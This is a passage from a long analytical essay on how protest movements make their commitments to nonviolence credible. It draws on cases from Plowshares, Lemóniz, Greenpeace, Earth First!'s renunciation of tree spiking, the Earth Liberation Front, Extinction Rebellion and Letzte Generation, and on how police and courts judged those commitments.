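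For its blockade of Diablo Canyon in September 1981, the Abalone Alliance again required training and published a short code. Participants promised to be open and respectful towards everyone they met, and not to use verbal or physical violence, damage property, carry weapons, bring alcohol or drugs, or run. Most of these rules have little to do with violence itself. They are useful because a marshal or reporter can see at once that someone is running or drunk, but not that he is about to lose his temper.

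The promise also lasted while the movement grew. Arrests at the site rose from about fifty in 1977 to nearly 500 in 1978 and about 1,900 in 1981, all under much the same commitment. Luck may have helped. As the blockade was ending, an engineer found that the company had used the wrong drawings for some of the plant's earthquake supports, and the regulator suspended its licence. Members could count this as a victory, and simulations by Thomas and colleagues suggest that people who can find a victory are less likely to turn to radical tactics. The company repaired the supports and the plant began commercial operation in 1985, so the case doesn't show that the rules stopped a reactor either.

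### Plowshares activists and the choice to stay

A much smaller group has deliberately damaged property for decades and still calls itself nonviolent. In September 1980, eight activists entered a General Electric plant in King of Prussia, Pennsylvania, hammered on two nose cones made for nuclear warheads and poured blood on documents. They took the name Plowshares from the prophet Isaiah, who wrote of people beating their swords into plowshares. *Plowshares History* (Laffin, 2019), written by a participant, reports that more than 200 people had taken part in about 101 such actions by 2019, 58 of them in the United States.

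Plowshares activists stay where they are and wait for the police. Nepstad's *Religion and War Resistance in the Plowshares Movement* begins with three nuns who damaged a missile site in 2002, then prayed and sang for nearly an hour before air force personnel arrived with guns drawn to arrest them. One of the nuns calmly explained what they had been doing.

Activists who stay at the scene risk prison. Laffin puts the average sentence at between one and two years and the longest at 18, and one priest, Carl Kabat, spent close to 18 years in prison altogether. A secret saboteur would have even more to lose by staying, so staying, like accepting arrest at a sit-in, is good evidence that someone isn't running a clandestine campaign. It also lets the authorities see exactly what the activists damaged and with what.

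Waiting for the police is weaker evidence that Plowshares activists would never hurt anyone, since some people who kill for a cause also wait for the police, or expect to die. Plowshares activists differ from them mainly in attacking objects rather than people, and in using tools too weak to do much damage. *Strategic Changes and Cultural Adaptations*, a paper on the movement's spread to Sweden and Britain, mentions that the first eight activists carried ordinary household hammers. An observer judging whether such people are dangerous to others should consider their targets and tools as well as whether they wait for the police.

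Some of the sharpest critics belong to the same Catholic pacifist circles. The movement descends from raids during the Vietnam War in which the priests Philip and Daniel Berrigan and others destroyed files at American draft offices. Dorothy Day, a strict pacifist who founded the Catholic Worker movement, said of these raids, "These acts are not ours." Her colleague Tom Cornell (2018), in *A Catholic Worker discussion on property destruction and nonviolence*, recalls that she did not count property damage as nonviolent. He agrees that weapons meant for killing the innocent may justly be destroyed, but doubts that destroying them is disarmament, because disarmament happens when people lay down their own weapons, and an owner whose weapon is broken may just buy a better one.

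Cornell also worries about the people who happen to be there. A nun who breaks into a weapons site may be at peace with the thought of being shot, but the young guard who shoots her has to live with it. Forest describes a similar concern in *Nonviolent Tactics*. In 1968 he and 13 others raided a draft office in Milwaukee. An elderly cleaner, a refugee from Ukraine, discovered them and wanted to call the police. Two of the raiders gently held her back, and she became hysterical. Forest still wondered 25 years later what would have happened if she had had a heart attack. The practical worry behind the broad definition of violence is that activists with good intentions can still harm others.

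In the same discussion, Michele Naar-Obed, who has taken part in Plowshares actions, replies that the actions don't have to be proven effective, because they carry out what she believes God asked for through Isaiah. She also names people the actions influenced, including a young sailor who read a leaflet and sought help to become a conscientious objector. Another supporter replies that Cornell lost this argument with the Berrigans years ago. Waging Nonviolence's *What makes protest violent?* (2009) quotes Nepstad telling an interviewer that peace movements were still debating the matter.

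Naar-Obed's reply may explain why the practice has lasted. Nepstad (2004) argues in *Disciples and Dissenters* that belief and moral commitment, as well as efficacy, shape Plowshares activists' choice of methods. Activists who never expected hammering on weapons to end the arms race have no reason to turn to stronger methods when it doesn't.

Even so, activists have not always kept to the custom of waiting for arrest. After their trial for burning draft files in Catonsville, Maryland, the Berrigan brothers and three others went underground instead of reporting to prison, which Day thought was a serious breach. Forest watched later raids on draft offices change from "hit and stay" to "hit and run", with the raiders leaving before anyone could identify them. He came to see these raids as politically motivated vandalism. The raids did much the same damage as before, but because the raiders no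 longer stayed to answer for it, outsiders lost their best reason to trust them.

Control is the weakest part of the Plowshares promise. Laffin describes long spiritual preparation, training and discussion of the risks, and a handful of people who have prepared together for months can know each other far better than a crowd at Seabrook could. But they have to plan in secret, because they couldn't get into a weapons plant if their plan were known. Forest found that secrecy filled the draft resistance with suspicion. His groups forced out people they took for informers, and as far as he could remember, they were wrong every time. Sometimes the real informer was one of the people they had trusted most. People who keep secrets from each other have difficulty policing their own group, and a secret group can't give its plan to the police, as the Clamshell Alliance did.

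### Killings at Lemóniz

In Spain's Basque Country, the armed separatist group ETA joined the fight against a nuclear plant without asking the peaceful opponents. The electricity company Iberduero began building two reactors at Lemóniz, on the coast near Bilbao, in 1972. More than 100,000 people marched against the plant in Bilbao in July 1977. ETA then bombed the site, killing two workers in 1978 and a third in 1979. In early 1981 it kidnapped the chief engineer, José María Ryan, demanded that the plant be demolished within a week, and killed him when the week was over. In May 1982 it killed Ángel Pascual, who directed the project.

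The marchers had not ordered any of this and could not prevent it, since a peaceful committee can expel only its own members and ETA was a separate organization. The state's conduct did not make restraint look safe either. In June 1979 a Civil Guard officer shot dead a young woman, Gladys del Estal, at an anti-nuclear protest in Tudela.

The movement could control its own response to Ryan's kidnapping and murder, but its members were divided. The killing brought huge crowds onto the streets and led to a general strike against ETA, and some of the protesters also opposed the plant. Others, closer to ETA's political allies, refused to condemn the killing or blamed Iberduero. Because a group loses so much trust when it stays silent after an attack, the opponents who had always been peaceful had reason to disown these allies as well as ETA.

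For the authorities, Lemóniz became a contest with ETA as well as an argument about energy. After Ryan's death, any concession to the marchers would also have looked like a concession to his killers. Kydd and Walter's model would predict less damage to trust here than where moderates seemed able to stop the attacks, since nobody thought the neighbourhood committees commanded ETA. But officials could believe the committees' promises and still refuse concessions, because their main worry was ETA, which had made no such promise, and they did not want to be seen rewarding murder.

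Construction stopped after Pascual's death, and the plant never opened. The killings frightened staff, added to the cost and made it hard for any company to finish the plant, so people who think violence works have some grounds for citing this case.

But Lemóniz had other problems besides ETA's campaign. Spanish electricity companies were deep in debt, demand had grown more slowly than they had planned for, and the Socialists, who came to power at the end of 1982, wanted fewer reactors. Their 1984 moratorium halted Lemóniz along with plants in other regions. Spain eventually cancelled five unfinished reactors, three of them in places where ETA had waged no such campaign. The Basque marches had also made the plant harder for politicians to support before ETA killed anyone there.

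Suppose, as an invented example, that Lemóniz had a 60% chance of cancellation without the killings and a 75% chance with them. The killings would then have made cancellation more likely, but in four out of five cases where the plant was cancelled, it would have been cancelled without them. Nobody can know the real percentages, which makes it hard to credit either the killings or the peaceful marches with the cancellation.

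ETA also had an easier task than most risk-focused movements, because it wanted to stop construction at one site, which the company could not move. Spain opened several other reactors during the 1980s, so ETA's five killings at most ended one project and did not stop the country from using nuclear power.

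## The environmental movement

The peaceful opponents of the Lemóniz plant could not expel ETA, because it had never been part of their movement. Environmental groups in North America and Britain have more often had to decide what to do about their own founders, manuals and slogans. These decisions test a commitment to nonviolence better than a founding statement does, because a group can lose something by making them.

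### Greenpeace and Paul Watson

Greenpeace began with voyages to protest against American nuclear tests at Amchitka, an island off Alaska. Paul Watson joined the second voyage in 1971 and later led expeditions against whalers and seal hunters. In March 1977, in Canada's Gulf of St Lawrence, he pulled a club from a sealer's hand, threw it into the sea and carried away the seal pup the man had meant to kill. By Watson's account in Howler Magazine, Greenpeace's board accused him of theft and vandalism and told him to apologise to the sealer. He refused and said he would do the same again. The board voted 11 to one to remove him, with Watson casting the only vote against, according to Greenpeace's *Paul Watson*.

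Greenpeace gave up Watson, a brave and prominent organiser, over a wooden club, years before he sank a ship. But the board had other reasons to remove him. Bob Hunter, one of Greenpeace's early leaders, wrote that Watson pushed everyone else aside and toured other Greenpeace offices "acting out the role of mutineer". A board that cared nothing about nonviolence might also have removed him for that, so the vote is weaker evidence of restraint than it first appears. Watson and Greenpeace would probably have parted anyway. EBSCO's *Watson Founds the Sea Shepherd Conservation Society* describes him as increasingly convinced that passive protest was failing, and as believing that force against property could be justified if it protected life.

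Watson founded Sea Shepherd the same year. Its method was "aggressive non-violence", which Nokkentved's *Paul Watson* explains as destroying the tools used to kill while never harming a living thing. Sea Shepherd sank two Icelandic whaling ships in harbour in 1986. It sank a Norwegian whaler in 1992 and badly damaged another in 1994. The owners repaired all four ships and sent them back to whaling. If he had stayed in Greenpeace, Watson's colleagues might have talked him out of some of this.

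Greenpeace also complains that people have blamed it for Sea Shepherd's attacks, often to damage its reputation. Watson argues in Sea Shepherd's *Greenpeace Meets George Orwell* that he was one of Greenpeace's founders, which Greenpeace denies. The dispute matters to both sides because a founder's conduct reflects on a group more than an ordinary member's does. Despite Watson's removal, some critics in Newfoundland and Labrador still hold Greenpeace responsible for inciting hostility to sealers while he led its campaign there.

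Greenpeace's later treatment of Sea Shepherd is better evidence of its restraint than the vote. When both groups had ships in the Southern Ocean, Watson publicly asked Greenpeace for the position of the Japanese whaling fleet. Greenpeace refused, saying it would share responsibility for whatever Sea Shepherd did with the information. A group that condemned its radical flank in public but valued it in private could easily have passed on the coordinates. Outsiders have some evidence besides Greenpeace's word that it didn't, because Watson would have had little reason to keep asking if it had.

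Greenpeace has also said clearly that it judges whether an act is violent by the nature of the act, not its result. Watson points out that no Sea Shepherd action has ever hurt anyone, and Greenpeace replies that holding a gun to someone's head is violent even if nobody fires. By this test, disabling a ship in Antarctic waters is violent because the crew could die. Greenpeace's own crews steer small boats between harpoons and whales, but it distinguishes between risking their lives and risking the whalers'. It also argues, on strategic grounds, that attacks would turn Japanese opinion in favour of whaling, but it calls nonviolence a principle it would never change, "not for anything".

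Decades later, Watson fell out with Sea Shepherd too. In his *Open Message to SS Supporters from CPW*, he objects to the "non-confrontational new direction" of its American branch, reports that the international board has dismissed him and announces a new foundation to continue his work. Removing him made each organisation's promise easier to believe but did not change what he was willing to do.

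### Earth First! and the injured mill worker

Earth First!, a radical American network founded around 1980, had no commitment to nonviolence to enforce. Dave Foreman, one of its founders, published a sabotage manual that sold more than 3,000 copies within a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Environmental ‘Warriors’ Use Radical Tactics to Make Point*. Its topics included tree spiking, the practice of putting metal into trees to deter companies from cutting them.

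In May 1987 a saw blade broke on a large nail inside a log at a Louisiana-Pacific mill in Cloverdale, California. A piece struck George Alexander, a 23-year-old worker, breaking his jaw in five places and cutting a vein in his neck. He later told his story to Judi Bari, a labour organiser who had joined Earth First! after the accident. *The Secret History of Tree Spiking* (Bari, 1993) recounts that Alexander had complained before the accident that the blade was cracked, and that he blamed the company as well as whoever had spiked the log. A supporter of the timber industry invited him to tour the country denouncing Earth First!, but he declined.

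Nobody has established who spiked the log. The sheriff questioned a local landowner who admitted spiking trees on his own property, but dropped the case without charging anyone. Bari was almost certain that Earth First! had not done it. She was not a neutral source, but newspapers had blamed the group without evidence.

Earth First!'s denial, even if true, did the group little good, because its activists had published instructions and taught workshops on spiking. Foreman told reporters that the injury was unfortunate but that he was more concerned about old forests, spotted owls, wolverines and salmon. Bari thought this attitude made the denial harder to believe. She concluded that it didn't matter who had spiked the log, because "if you advocate a tactic, you had better be prepared to take responsibility".

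Attitudes to tree spiking changed slowly. In June 1987 Darryl Cherney, a songwriter and Earth First! organiser, said that anyone who had advocated it "has to rethink their position" (quoted in Ongerth, *If Somebody Kills Themselves, Just Blame it on Earth First!*). Yet two years later he released an album with four songs in favour of it.

One of those songs angered Gene Lawhorn, an Oregon mill worker who admired Earth First!'s blockades. A saw near him had once hit a spike and thrown metal around him. In March 1990 he spoke beside Bari at a conference in Eugene, Oregon, called spiking "a cowardly violent act" and challenged her to renounce it. According to Ongerth, in *Spike a Tree for Jesus*, she agreed at once, and about 20 Earth First! activists at the conference decided by consensus to do the same. Ongerth's history strongly favours Bari, but it reproduces Lawhorn's speech in full.

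### What the renunciation covered

Ten organisers announced the decision on 11 April 1990 outside a Louisiana-Pacific mill. In their statement, Northern California Earth First! (1990) said that mill workers were neighbours who should be allies, and that spiking put them in danger. The organisers asked others to stop but claimed no power to make them, since Earth First! had no formal membership and each local group set its own policies.

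The renunciation was limited. It applied only to northern California, though activists in southern Oregon made a similar announcement. The organisers still defended the sabotage of machinery, which they called "a time-honored tradition among industrial workers". In a separate release, Cherney wrote that they would go on selling Foreman's manual and singing the spiking songs, with disclaimers, and would not normally condemn people who spiked trees. He also wrote that the decision was "not irrevocable, should the forest situation worsen". Since the movement expected the forests to go on disappearing, it had in effect told people when it might reverse the decision.

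Cherney also said it was odd for his local groups to renounce tree spiking, since they had never done it. If he was right, they only had to stop praising it. Earth First! activists elsewhere had spiked trees since 1983, so the renunciation comes close to a movement giving up one of its own tactics, but the groups that renounced spiking were not the ones that had used it.

### Who believed it

Many timber workers welcomed the announcement, according to Ongerth's *The Ghosts of Mississippi Will be Watchin’*. They had good reasons to believe it, since workers had asked for this particular promise and some of them knew the organisers personally. They could also see that the organisers were about to fall out with Foreman and much of their own movement over it. A group that still favoured spiking would be unlikely to start that fight to please a few mill workers. Lawhorn was convinced enough to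 become a committed Earth First! activist. But workers who were already angry with their employers over layoffs may also have wanted to believe the promise.

The timber companies and their allies rejected it. Some of their replies, such as a comparison with terrorists in Beirut, were only abuse, but others had some merit:

- Shep Tucker of Louisiana-Pacific complained that Earth First! was "renouncing and not denouncing" spiking. He had noticed a deliberate choice, because a planning letter from an Oregon organiser, Karen Wood, had told speakers to use the first word and avoid the second.
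- Irv Fletcher, who led Oregon's main labour federation, wanted Earth First! to renounce damage to workers' equipment as well. Many loggers were small contractors who owned their machines, so sabotage could ruin a family without troubling a corporation.
- An industry lobbyist, Mark Rey, found the timing suspicious. A few weeks earlier, Cherney had said on national television that if he had a fatal disease he would strap a bomb to himself and blow up a dam or a timber company's building. The broadcast left out his next words, which specified that he would do it at night after everyone had gone home.

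John Campbell, an executive at Pacific Lumber, showed a local business club a piece of spiked log that the company said it had found in its mill two weeks before. The company's safety coordinator admitted that nobody knew where the tree had come from. But even a recent spike would have proved little, because the organisers had promised only to discourage spiking. Such a modest promise is hard to break and therefore hard to test. Press coverage also made it hard for the public to judge. The San Francisco Chronicle praised the organisers' decision under a headline that called the group eco-terrorists, and the New York Times described Bari as an advocate of spiking.

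### The nonviolence code of Redwood Summer

The same organisers made a stronger promise for Redwood Summer, a season of mass protest against logging that they were preparing. Their code banned weapons, damage to property and violence towards anyone, "verbal or physical". Participants had to agree to the code and take nonviolence training. Cherney said the organisers had already told one man to leave for inciting violence at an earlier protest.

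Because this code banned sabotage, it met Fletcher's objection for as long as the campaign lasted, but it did not reassure some natural allies. Gail Lucas, who led the Sierra Club's forestry work in California, warned that even well-meaning recruits trained in nonviolence could "present a potential for violence". Her worry was reasonable, since the organisers expected thousands of strangers to arrive in towns where people were losing their jobs. Local activists answered that the violence so far had come from the other side.

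More than 3,000 people joined the protest, and the organisers reported in the Earth First! Journal's *Redwood Summer II* that it stayed nonviolent even after a bomb exploded in Bari's car that May. The organisers were judging their own protest, but many people with cameras and a strong motive to catch any lapse were watching, so a serious attack by protesters would probably have become widely known.

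### Forged statements

Soon after the press conference, leaflets appeared in the name of "Arcata Earth First!". Their author rejected the renunciation and promised to spike trees and "even resort to violence if necessary". Ongerth writes that no such group existed, and whoever wrote the leaflets misspelled Cherney's first name. A member of a pro-timber group later told the FBI that some of her fellow activists liked to write fake Earth First! press releases.

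The companies helped to spread the leaflets. Pacific Lumber had to release some internal memos during a lawsuit. In one from 18 April 1990, quoted in *The PALCO Papers* (Bari 1991), its public affairs manager noticed the misspelling and wrote, "we are not sure who put it out". The company's public relations firm still sent a leaflet to newspapers, and a San Francisco reporter criticised it for doing so a week later. Bari slightly overstates the memo in calling it an acknowledgement that the leaflet was fake, but a company with such doubts should not have circulated the leaflet as Earth First!'s work. Louisiana-Pacific handed out copies at a compulsory meeting for workers, according to a union complaint that Ongerth cites.

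The forgery worked partly because the renunciation made it plausible. The organisers had just announced that each group could set its own policy, so a reporter might expect a dissenting group in Arcata, and the local press described infighting. MuckRock's *A glimpse inside the FBI Investigation into Judi Bari and Earth First!* found that the bureau's file on Bari also included a flyer, supplied by a pro-timber group, that was almost certainly fake.

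A reporter could have looked for the Arcata group in the directory of local contacts that the Earth First! Journal (1990) regularly printed. But the directory also put activists at risk. In April 1990 a club of hostile dirt bikers reprinted it and suggested that readers track down the people listed and "reason" with them. A movement under threat might do better to give journalists one telephone number for checking whether a statement is genuine.

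### Resistance inside Earth First!

Most of Earth First! refused to join the renunciation of tree spiking. The Journal printed the statement with a note that it had left some activists "confused or dismayed", and directed readers to a letter against it. Foreman wrote to Bari to oppose the decision. Paul Watson, 13 years after leaving Greenpeace, defended spiking in the Journal and called loggers "pathetic foot-soldiers" of the timber companies. Lawhorn replied on the next page. The movement split in 1990, and Foreman resigned. Fifth Estate's *Split in Earth First!* (1990) lists the renunciation among the causes of the split, along with a dispute over whether to take up social justice.

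Bari and Cherney later studied the known cases of spiking and found none that had clearly saved a stand of trees. In some places spiking had broken up coalitions that might otherwise have won. That Green Union Guy (2015), in *The Secret History of Tree Spiking, Part 3*, summarises and agrees with this research, but reports that no groups beyond northern California and southern Oregon ever joined the renunciation. Opponents argued that so little old forest was left that they could not risk giving up a weapon. Mike Roselle, a co-founder of Earth First! who had signed the 1990 statement, publicly withdrew his support for it in late 1992 for much the same reason. Readers should expect such reversals when a commitment is described as "not irrevocable".

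Practice may have changed more than policy. That Green Union Guy believes that most groups never spiked trees after 1990, whatever they thought of the tactic, although nobody can count secret acts reliably. By 1994, Bari went further, wanting Earth First! to stop associating itself with any sabotage and to leave it to anonymous "elves in the woods". This would have protected the group's reputation, but outsiders cannot tell whether a movement has given up sabotage or only stopped talking about it.

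### The Earth Liberation Front

In a 1997 message reprinted in Pickering's *The Earth Liberation Front 1997–2002*, anonymous activists from the Earth Liberation Front (ELF) announced that they had "no command structure, no spokespersons, no office". The ELF's three guidelines were to do as much economic damage as possible to those who profit from destroying nature, to educate the public, and to take "all necessary precautions against harming life". Anyone who accepted its ideology and followed the guidelines could act in the ELF's name.

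Under this arrangement, the claim to harm no one was almost impossible to disprove. If someone deliberately injured a person, supporters could say that he had broken the guidelines and so had never belonged to the ELF. Outsiders couldn't check who belonged, and nobody had the authority to expel him. A single anonymous cell could also withdraw the promise for everyone. The SPLC's *Environmental Faction Decides to 'Pick Up the Gun'* reports that when activists claimed an arson at a Forest Service laboratory in Pennsylvania in August 2002, they announced a turn towards violence. Other cells may have disagreed, but the public couldn't tell which cell spoke for the rest.

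Officials accepted part of the claim. In *Testimony of James F. Jarboe, Domestic Terrorism Section*, Jarboe told Congress on behalf of the FBI that animal rights groups, including the closely related Animal Liberation Front, had generally avoided harming people. His colleague Lewis (2005) said the same of most environmental extremists, although they and animal rights activists had claimed more than 1,200 criminal incidents since 1990. Lewis also saw signs of change, including explosive devices and threats to employees. But the FBI's definition of eco-terrorism included violence against property, so the ELF could have kept its promise and still been a terrorist group in the bureau's view.

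Arson also made the promise of nonviolence hard to believe. In 2007 a federal court in Oregon sentenced ten members of a cell that had carried out arsons in five western states. Markowitz Herbold's *Oregon's Historic Case of Eco-sabotage* reports that defence lawyers said their clients had taken extraordinary precautions. The prosecutor replied that "it was pure luck that no one was injured", according to CounterVortex's *ELF militants convicted of (dubious) “terrorism”*.

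The cell set about 20 fires, which is too small a number to show which side was right. If each fire had a 1% chance of injuring someone, the chance of no injuries in 20 fires was 82%, so the precautions could have been good. But if the risk was 10% a fire, the chance of no injuries was still 12%, and few people would call a one in ten risk of injury nonviolent. Arson would be violent by Greenpeace's test in either case, because a fire can trap a night watchman or a firefighter whom nobody expected to be there.

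The ELF also meant to frighten people. The 1997 message listed "to scare the rich" among its aims. When Judge Ann Aiken sentenced Stanislas Meyerhoff, one of the ten, she told him, "It was your intent to scare and frighten other people" (Barnard, 2007, *Earth Liberation Front arsonist sentenced to 13 years*). She added that his crimes had led people to unfairly see law-abiding environmentalists as radicals. Eight of the ten received longer sentences under a provision for terrorism. Civil liberties lawyers objected that the government had never before sought this for property crimes that caused no injury and were not intended to, according to Fifth Estate's *Ten ELF/ALF Activists Sentenced* (2007).

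The public had less information than the court, and the ELF's own publicists made its claim to be nonviolent less believable. Leslie James Pickering, who ran its press office with a colleague, recalls sometimes telling reporters who asked about violence that they hadn't seen anything yet. He stopped calling the ELF nonviolent after September 2001, and he admits that he had earlier held back his views because the wider movement liked people to think the group was nonviolent. The label was therefore partly public relations, as some readers had suspected.

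### Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil

Extinction Rebellion, which began in Britain in 2018, also let people act in its name if they accepted its principles. Unlike the ELF, it had public meetings, training and known organisers who could disown an action. One of its ten principles commits it to nonviolence for a strategic reason, as the most effective way to bring about change. Its code for protesters closely resembles Redwood Summer's. It bans weapons, alcohol, drugs and physical or verbal violence. It also bans masks, so that people can be held to account for what they do.

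The principles did not settle how much disruption was acceptable. In 2019 Roger Hallam, a co-founder, wanted to use drones to disrupt Heathrow Airport. Many members objected, but he and others went ahead under a separate name, Heathrow Pause. That October, a few activists climbed onto a London Underground train during the morning rush, although most members who answered an internal poll had opposed the idea. Furious commuters dragged them down. The group expressed regret afterwards, but a few people had still decided what millions saw on the news.

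Extinction Rebellion also had to decide whether nonviolence allowed damage to property. In April 2021 some of its activists broke windows at the London headquarters of Barclays bank and waited for the police. Like the Plowshares activists, they gave the public some evidence that they would take responsibility for the damage, but a bank employee who considered breaking windows violent had no reason to change her mind.

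At the end of 2022, Extinction Rebellion's British branch published a statement headed "We Quit", saying it would temporarily stop using public disruption as its main tactic. It then invited people to a large, lawful gathering outside Parliament in April 2023, on the same weekend as the London Marathon. Its organisers assured the race director that they would not disrupt the runners, and the race went ahead undisturbed. The assurance was useful evidence because it was specific and anyone could check it within days. The broader change was a less reliable guide to the future, since the group had called it temporary, and the group later returned to blockades and occupations.

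Just Stop Oil, which many people from Extinction Rebellion joined, took the opposite approach in 2022. It blocked roads, including the M25 during the week that the opinion survey covered, and threw soup at a Van Gogh painting protected by glass. It required nonviolence training and said it let emergency vehicles through its roadblocks. Its activists also smashed the displays on petrol pumps, so its idea of nonviolence allowed some damage to property.

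In March 2025 Just Stop Oil announced that it would end its direct action after a last march in London the following month. It said it had won, because the government had adopted its original demand for no new oil and gas licences. Long prison sentences and exhaustion may also have contributed, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each mattered. The reason for stopping could affect whether the group is more likely to start again after a change in policy or after its organisers leave prison.

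Just Stop Oil also did not renounce violence in the announcement, since it had always called its disruption nonviolent. The announcement ended one group's campaign but did not bind the people who had taken part, and Hallam had already helped to found several groups, one after another. The code of the next group that experienced activists join is a better guide to what they will do next.

### Cost, clarity and enforcement

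| Commitment | What it cost | How clear it was | How the group enforced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenpeace's nonviolence | A prominent organiser, who then became a rival | Very clear, because it judges the danger of an act | A board vote and a refusal to help Sea Shepherd |
| Northern California's renunciation of spiking | Unity with the rest of Earth First! | Clear on spiking, but allowed other sabotage | Persuasion only |
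| Redwood Summer's code | Willing recruits and the use of sabotage | Very clear | Compulsory training and exclusion |
| The ELF's rule against harming life | Little, since it still allowed arson | Vague about "necessary" precautions | None |
| Extinction Rebellion's principles | Some members who wanted harsher action | Clear on people, disputed on property and disruption | Training and public disavowal |
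| Just Stop Oil's 2025 announcement | Its main tactic | Clear on this group, silent on later ones | None once the group had stopped |

The second column leaves out personal sacrifice because including it would make the ranking misleading. The ELF's arsonists risked longer prison sentences than anyone in Greenpeace or at Redwood Summer, but this showed only their resolve. The organisers who renounced spiking risked far less, but the mill workers who knew them believed them because the organisers had risked their standing with people who still approved of spiking.

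Enforcing a commitment to nonviolence depended heavily on whether anyone controlled who could act in the group's name. Greenpeace's board could decide who represented Greenpeace, and Redwood Summer's organisers could decide who joined their protests. But nobody could stop a forger from signing statements as Earth First! or an arsonist from signing as the Earth Liberation Front. A decentralised movement can keep its local groups independent and still reserve its name for those that accept its code, provided it publishes the code and answers quickly when someone asks whether a statement is genuine.

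## How police, courts and governments judge a movement's promise

Six weeks after Earth First! groups in northern California renounced tree spiking, a bomb exploded under Judi Bari's seat as she drove through Oakland. It broke her pelvis and injured Darryl Cherney, who was touring with her to recruit for Redwood Summer. Police thought the pair had been carrying the bomb, and arrested Bari in her hospital bed about three hours after the explosion and Cherney that night.

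The Ninth Circuit's *Mendocino Envt'l Center v. Mendocino County* (1999) lists what the police told a judge to get a warrant to search Bari's home. Some of it was physical evidence, such as an FBI agent's view that the bomb had been where Bari could have seen it. The rest was about the movement. A sergeant believed that Earth First! was a "violent terrorist group", and two activists had told the police that it had a violent reputation. The list doesn't mention the renunciation or the nonviolence code for Redwood Summer.

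Police can reasonably consider a group's reputation, and Earth First! had earned some of its reputation by selling a sabotage manual. But a history of damaging bulldozers is poor evidence that someone would knowingly carry a bomb in her car. Bari had also reported several death threats, which suggested that someone else might have planted it.

Officers gave the press incriminating information about Bari and Cherney, much of it false. Prosecutors found no evidence against the two activists and, within two months, declined to bring charges. Bari and Cherney sued, and in 2002 a jury found that three FBI agents and three Oakland police officers had violated their rights and awarded $4.4 million (Nieves, 2002, *Environmentalists Win Bombing Lawsuit*). By then Bari had been dead for five years and Redwood Summer had been over for twelve. A movement can't rely on courts to correct a false accusation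 in time to help it.

### Undercover police

Police can judge a group by more than its reputation if one of their officers attends its meetings. British police units placed officers in protest groups from 1968 onward, often for years. One officer, Mark Kennedy, spent about seven years among environmental activists under a false name. In April 2009 police arrested 114 people who had gathered at a school in Nottingham to plan the occupation of a coal-fired power station. A jury later convicted 20 of them of conspiracy to commit aggravated trespass.

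Kennedy had secretly recorded the activists' planning, but the defence never received the recordings and the jury never heard them. When the Court of Appeal quashed the 20 convictions in 2011, it found that the recordings tended to support the activists' claim that they meant to act carefully and avoid injuries. The state had better evidence of their restraint than any reporter or power company could have obtained.

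An undercover officer resembles the outside monitors discussed earlier, except that the group never agreed to admit him. He is harder to fool than an invited monitor because members don't know they are being watched. But police usually keep his reports secret to protect him, so a peaceful group loses privacy without gaining public trust. Officials who learn from his reports that a group is harmless could at least stop calling it dangerous in public.

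Infiltrators can also change the behaviour they are supposed to observe. If an officer helps to plan a crime, nobody can be sure what the group would have done without him. The Court of Appeal thought that Kennedy had gone well beyond what his superiors authorised and was arguably an agent provocateur. In 2012 a member of Parliament accused another officer, Bob Lambert, who had infiltrated animal rights activists in the 1980s, of planting an incendiary device in a department store. Lambert denies it.

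Discovering an infiltrator makes in-group policing harder. Kennedy and other officers had deceived women in the movement into sexual relationships, and in 2021 a tribunal found that the police had violated the human rights of one of the women, Kate Wilson. Activists who have lived through this may shun newcomers, the people a movement most needs to know better. They may also suspect anyone who wants to report a threat to the police. This is another reason for a group to choose its police contacts in advance and tell every member who they are.

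Infiltrating protest groups may gain the state little. In 2023 the judge leading a public inquiry into undercover policing concluded that the results of the main London unit's first 14 years had not justified its methods. He thought only a few of the groups it had infiltrated were legitimate targets. His findings suggest that police who infiltrate protest groups in general will mostly collect information about peaceful people, though they don't rule out using an informant against people who are preparing an attack.

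### Sabotage, hammers and irrigation reservoirs

Governments also disagree with each other, and with their own courts, about what property damage reveals about a group. In July 2012 Megan Rice, an 82-year-old nun, and two other Plowshares activists broke into the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, where the United States stores weapons-grade uranium. They painted slogans, chipped a wall with hammers and stayed until a guard came, as is Plowshares custom. A jury convicted them of damaging government property and of sabotage. The judge sentenced Rice to just under three years in prison and the two men to just over five.

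In 2015 a federal appeals court reversed the sabotage convictions by two votes to one. The sabotage law required an intent to interfere with the national defence, and the majority did not think cutting fences and hammering on a wall could affect the country's ability to fight a war. The court upheld the convictions for damaging property, and the three left prison that month after about two years. In the appeal, their choice of weak tools mattered more than their promise of nonviolence, because it made the government's account of their intentions hard to believe.

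French law allows the government to dissolve a group that incites violence against people or property. In June 2023 the government used this power against Les Soulèvements de la Terre, an environmental movement that opposed large irrigation reservoirs and called sabotage "disarmament". Three months earlier, protesters and police had fought a battle at a reservoir site in Sainte-Soline, in western France.

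The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, annulled the dissolution that November. It agreed with the government that the movement had incited violence against property, but found that it had not incited violence against people. The court judged dissolution disproportionate, partly because the incitement had only limited effects. A group that accepts sabotage could therefore survive in France, though the court did not call the movement nonviolent.

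On the same day, the court upheld the dissolution of an anti-fascist group in Lyon that had published messages approving of violence against the police. It also said that a group can be guilty of incitement if it fails to use its moderation tools when people post explicit calls to violence on its pages. For a French group, moderation is therefore a legal safeguard as well as a way to find threats early. But the rule might also persuade some groups to close their forums to avoid liability, and despairing members would then lose a place to talk to calmer ones.

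### When an open group looks like a criminal organisation

Letzte Generation, a German climate group, did much of what earlier chapters would recommend. Its members blocked roads under their own names, waited for the police and explained themselves in court. Prosecutors still investigated the group under section 129 of the criminal code, which covers organisations formed to commit crimes. In May 2024, prosecutors in Neuruppin charged five members under that section over protests that included interfering with oil pipelines.

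Section 129 of Germany's criminal code can apply to a movement that commits no violence. It covers a lasting, organised association of more than two people whose purpose or activity is to commit offences with a maximum sentence of at least two years. Blocking a road can count as coercion, which carries up to three years. The law exempts groups whose crimes are only a minor part of what they do. Openness offers little protection from such a law, because public recruitment, training and fundraising help prosecutors prove that an organisation exists.

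German officials disagreed about whether the group was a criminal organisation. Prosecutors in Berlin, where many of the blockades took place, saw no grounds for a case under section 129, while a court in Munich found enough suspicion to justify searches. During raids in May 2023, the Bavarian authorities took over the group's website and posted a notice calling it a criminal organisation. They had to withdraw the notice because no court had ruled that it was one.

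Some local officials were willing to bargain. In February 2023 the mayor of Hanover wrote to parties in the federal parliament supporting some of the group's demands, and the group ended its blockades in the city. Critics called this giving in to blackmail, with some justification, because the group was offering to stop breaking the law in return. But the group's promise was specific and easy to check, like Extinction Rebellion's assurance to the London Marathon.

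### What British courts expect from lawbreakers

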